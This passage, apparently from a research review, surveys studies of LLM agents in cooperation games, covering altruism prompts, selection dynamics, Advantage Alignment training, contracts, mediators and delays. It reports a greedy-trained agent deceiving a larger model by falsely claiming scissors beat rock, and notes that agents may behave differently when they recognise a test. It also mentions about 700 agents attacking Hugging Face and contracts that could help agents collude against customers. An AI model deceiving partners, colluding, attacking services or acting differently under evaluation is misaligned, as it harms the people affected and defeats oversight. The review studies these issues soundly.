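The altruists starved because they took few fish even when this did little for their neighbours. From the study's settings, we calculate that the harsh lake can replace at most 15 fish a round (1.5 per villager) and the rich lake 45 (4.5 per villager). Fish left in a nearly full lake hardly multiply, so a villager who takes very little from the rich lake goes hungry without leaving her neighbours much more to catch. An agent with α = 1 that understood the lake would have fished harder. But the instructions described a behaviour, such as fishing moderately, rather than a weight on the neighbours' payoffs, and some villagers kept to that behaviour where it did no good.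 Gupta and colleagues add that agents tended to stick to their first norm because they only read about successful neighbours and did not directly copy those neighbours' strategies.

The villagers' proposed policies for the rich lake show the same difference. In the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, GPT-4o's villagers began at full effort and gradually came down to "0.6 or lower", which sets a maximum effort but no minimum. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut their effort to 0.6 by round 10, but they allowed anyone who was short of food to fish more. By round 40 they were proposing that everyone contribute part of their catch to a common pool.

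The choice of model affected survival more than the instruction did. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the share of altruists for 2%. In the harsh lake, the share of altruists had no clear effect overall, because it helped only the larger models. Voting also helped. In a further test, groups that could vote but could not see how their neighbours were doing survived for 27 rounds on average, and for 38 if they started out selfish. Groups that could do neither survived for 16. A run ended when a single villager starved, so a short survival time doesn't always mean that the whole group was in trouble.

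### Altruism written as a program

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested instructions, in groups of up to 256 agents. They asked three models for strategies that were "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial", and for others that were "selfish" or a synonym. Each model described its strategies in words and then turned each one into a short program, which played the game by itself. A developer could read such a program before deploying it.

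To compare the programs, the researchers ran each one against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents. The table shows how often the collective and selfish programs cooperated, on average, in three games: a public goods game, a game in which the group has to reach a threshold to avert a disaster, and a game involving a shared resource.

| Model | Public goods (collective, selfish) | Disaster (collective, selfish) | Shared resource (collective, selfish) |
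|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

The instructions clearly changed behaviour, but the same words produced much less cooperation from Gemini than from the other two models. Most collective strategies were also conditional. In the public goods game, Gemini's were closest on average to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while the other models' were closer to a rule that required only one cooperator. An agent with a high enough α would contribute in this game whatever the others did, so these models seem to have interpreted "altruistic" as something closer to "willing to reciprocate".

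Language models prompted to be cooperative can produce strategies that give some protection against selfish partners. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced for two-player games when prompted to be cooperative or aggressive. The cooperative strategies cooperated with one another at least 99% of the time. Against aggressive strategies, their cooperation rate fell to 3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for Claude 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

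In the disaster game, the collective strategies cooperated too much. Each round, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 for itself. In a group of 64, the total is therefore 160 if exactly 32 agents contribute and 128 if all of them do. Willis and colleagues correctly count the difference as a loss, but an altruist might accept it. The total is 159 with 33 contributors but only 33 with 31, so agents that can't talk to one another have good reason to contribute more than they need to.

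The effect of the instructions varied by model and game. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT agents collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, while groups of Gemini agents did well even when every strategy was selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' until the final round. But in the shared-resource game, a group of 64 Gemini agents reached only half of the possible welfare range even when all of them had collective instructions.

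### Default cooperation that ignores the stakes

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, observed default behaviour in a different disaster game. Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below the target of 120 units, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability p. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units.

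At a risk of 90%, paying is worthwhile for the group because each player keeps 20 if the group reaches the target and can expect only 4 if nobody pays. At a risk of 10%, each player still keeps 20 if the group reaches the target but can expect 36 if nobody pays, so an altruist who isn't unusually risk-averse would want nobody to contribute. At zero risk, a contribution loses money and benefits nobody.

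The researchers had six copies of the same model play together. They then repeated some games with plainer wording and a statement that the player cared only about its own final payoff. The table shows the average total contribution per player.

| Model | Default, no risk | Default, 10% and 90% risk combined | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
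| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models paid about as much with no risk as with some. Concern for the other players can't explain this, because with no risk the money helped nobody. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contribution appropriately to the risk, and only when it had a stated goal. Strong risk aversion could explain why some models paid the same at 10% and 90% risk, but not why they paid at zero. By contrast, human groups in the original version of this game reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

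When the researchers separately asked which of two plans earned more, three of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT) mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

The models responded a little better to their partners. When the other five players were scripted never to contribute, the group could not reach the target, so the best choice was to contribute nothing. All five models still contributed something. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost stopped once it was clear from the record that the group could no longer succeed, while Qwen and Grok went on to contribute another 12 and 11 units on average, respectively. Some models contributed less when their partners were generous. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when the other five players were Grok.

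Relying on a fixed habit can also make a group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target exactly in every game. When Qwen replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last.

Default behavior also varies from one game to another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents could contribute up to 20 tokens to a group fund. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated almost every time and gave about half their tokens, while Grok gave 1.5 on average and Qwen gave nothing. Yet a version of Grok was the most generous player in Huynh and colleagues' game, and a version of Qwen contributed nearly an equal share. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of a model's altruism coefficient.

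Researchers can estimate such a coefficient by fitting a formula to an agent's choices, but the estimate may not be stable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people put an average weight of 0.34 on their partner, while agents built on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, put 0.21. The agents' average ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which two personas the researchers paired, even though the personas differed in attitude to risk rather than concern for others.

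### What selection favours

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and instruction. Users compared payoffs and tended to copy those who were doing better. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

| | Public goods | Disaster | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
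| Groups of 4: users with collective instructions | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4: welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 64: users with collective instructions | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Groups of 64: welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In small groups, cooperators sometimes meet only one another and do well, and others then imitate them. If half of all users have collective instructions, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but a group of 64 almost never will. In the public goods game, an agent also loses less by contributing in a small group, because it gets back half of what it puts in when there are four players but only about 3% when there are 64.

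Huynh and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that a larger population can favour the better cooperator. But they kept each group at six players and varied the number of agents from which groups were drawn. When the whole population is one group, agents can compare themselves only with their own partners, and whoever paid least has the most left. In that case, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. With 30 agents spread over many groups, a model that makes its own group fail also loses to models in groups that succeed. At moderate and high risk, selection then favoured Gemini, which pays exactly its share.

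So cooperators benefit from small groups within a large population. Huynh and colleagues also cite a study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts became selfish when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on whole groups.

### Training on rewards, and meeting a selfish partner

Some researchers change the model itself. Tennant and colleagues (2025), whose method *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) sets out, train a model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the reward

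R = game payoff + α × moral judgement of the action

The α in this formula is a weight on following a moral standard, which may be unrelated to the partner's payoff. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* replaces the judgement of the action with a second model's score for the first model's moral reasoning. Nobody had checked these scores against human judgements, and the first model might learn to write good moral reasoning without acting on it.

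*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples derived from a chosen utility function. A fairly small set of examples greatly changed the model's behaviour, but its actions were not always consistent with its stated beliefs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can work than evidence about how current models behave.

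In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to an altruism coefficient of 1. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. Each agent averages 50 a round if the one with the winning hand always takes all the coins, and 27.5 if both always claim them all.

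The researchers trained some agents on the sum of both rewards, some on their own reward, and others with a method called Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, an action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the agent's recent advantages by the partner's current one. As a result, training also strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly, so the partner does best by treating the agent well.

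The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round.

| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Trained on its own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Agents trained to maximize the sum of all agents' rewards did almost perfectly with each other but very badly against a greedy partner, much like the altruistic assistants in an earlier section. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, but they also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat.

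We can read the table as a game between two developers who each choose a training method. If the other developer trains on the sum, greedy training scores highest, so mutual altruism is not an equilibrium. Mutual greed and mutual Advantage Alignment are both equilibria. A developer choosing between them does better with Advantage Alignment if more than about 10% of partners use it and the rest are greedy. The 10% figure is rough because it depends on the difference between 27.5 and 26.2, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

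The method has other limits. It needs the partner's rewards during training, although the finished agent doesn't need them. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents anyway. The successful agents all came from one small family of models from 2024, and training a model from another family failed altogether.

Training on an agent's own reward, by contrast, reliably produced greed in several model families, even when the models began by cooperating. One such agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers had not trained for the game. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, which had little time to reason, accepted this. A greedy learner trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

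Models also differ in how they respond to betrayal. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) put one treacherous agent into groups of language-model agents that could send messages. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek and Mixtral switched to permanent defection in every trial, sometimes before anyone had betrayed them. Qwen did so in only 11 of 44 trials. Continuing to cooperate could save a group after a single mistake, but it also lets a determined exploiter keep taking advantage of the group.

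### Cooperation among self-interested agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed altruism as far as they could by telling six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. With no further help, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added four rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. Repetition lets the same players meet again, and reputation lets new partners see an agent's record. The game of the two assistants illustrates the other two, which are less familiar.

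The assistants could sign a contract under which an assistant that refuses to help pays 2 units to the other's user. Like the legal fine in an earlier section, this makes helping A's best choice whatever B does, even at α = 0, but here the other user receives the money. The assistants could also hand over their decisions to a mediator, a third party that announces its rule in advance. If both hand over, the mediator makes both help. If only one does, the mediator refuses on its behalf. Handing over is never worse for A than refusing, and it is better if B hands over too.

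The models themselves had to propose and vote on the contracts and mediators. In the table, 0 stands for the payoff when everyone defects and 1 for the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rule | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
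| Reputation, with partners' partners also on record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection lowered welfare in Willis and colleagues' simulation by spreading selfish instructions, but it raised welfare here because the rules rewarded cooperation more than defection, and models that failed to cooperate died out. For a designer who expects agents to compete, changing the rules therefore seems safer than relying on the agents' altruism.

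All four rules can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences come from how the models handled them. Reputation did worst. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Other reputation designs may do better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents spread gossip about one another and helped a persistent defector less and less. With most models, they also did better than a pair of attackers who praised each other and slandered everyone else.

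Contracts work only if someone enforces them, mediators only if both sides trust them, and repetition only if the same partners meet again. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all four rules. The rules don't protect outsiders either. In one of the games in *CoopEval*, a version of the traveller's dilemma, the players cooperate by both setting the highest price. If customers had to pay that price, the contracts that worked well in the game would help the players collude.

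### When replies come late

Cooperation based on reciprocity can break down even when the agents' motives stay the same. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing a move every second. All the agents had the goal of maximising their own reward and the same agreeable but anxious and careless personality. The researchers varied only how long each move took to reach the other player.

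The agents cooperated most when there was no delay. At delays of 5 and 10 seconds they exploited each other much more often, and at 15 and 20 seconds cooperation partly recovered. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both showed this pattern, although there were only ten games for each delay.

A delay makes defection more tempting because punishment arrives later. One agent interpreted its partner's lack of retaliation as patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovered at long delays because there were fewer chains of retaliation. A simple program that usually copied its partner, and otherwise defected more often as the delay grew, produced a similar curve. The recovery might be smaller in a longer game. With a 20-second delay, a defection takes 20 seconds to register and the reply another 20, so a 60-second game has room for little more than one exchange.

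Altruism has an advantage here because an altruistic agent can cooperate without the threat of retaliation. If a lone cooperator gets 0, as is usual, the payoffs are those of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game from an earlier section, in which an agent with α above 2/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. A slow connection therefore wouldn't change its choice.

### From simple games to deployment

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons why behaviour in games like these may not carry over to real use.

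One problem with these experiments is that the games are too simple. But in more realistic games, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or just failed to understand the situation.

Language models are also sensitive to wording. When Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35. When they merely rephrased the rules, Grok's fell from 35 to 21. The models' training data also includes discussions of the famous games. Piche and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma by leaving out its name and calling the two actions A and B, though a model might still recognise the payoffs.

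The Foundation also argues that current agents are not very strategic, so they may cooperate because they miss opportunities to gain by defecting. Such cooperation could disappear as agents improve. The contrast between GPT-4o and the newer models in *CoopEval* fits this argument, although differences in training could also explain it. The objection probably applies more to the small, cheap models in most of these experiments than to the strongest agents of 2026. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July pursued a goal together with some determination.

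Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A game about villagers and a lake is very different from the work companies give AI agents, so a model could easily identify it as a test.

The Foundation suggests measuring agents' properties one at a time, across many tasks, and studying separately how each property affects interactions between agents. Its list includes altruism, spite, impartiality and how easily others can exploit an agent. It doesn't assume that altruism is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and the setting it works in. Simulated dilemmas would still be useful for checking whether groups of agents with known properties behave as predicted.

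Even good measurements may not stay valid for long. Developers now shape a model's motives mainly by fine-tuning it to be helpful and harmless, and the Foundation doubts that measurements of these models tell us much about future agents trained for other purposes.
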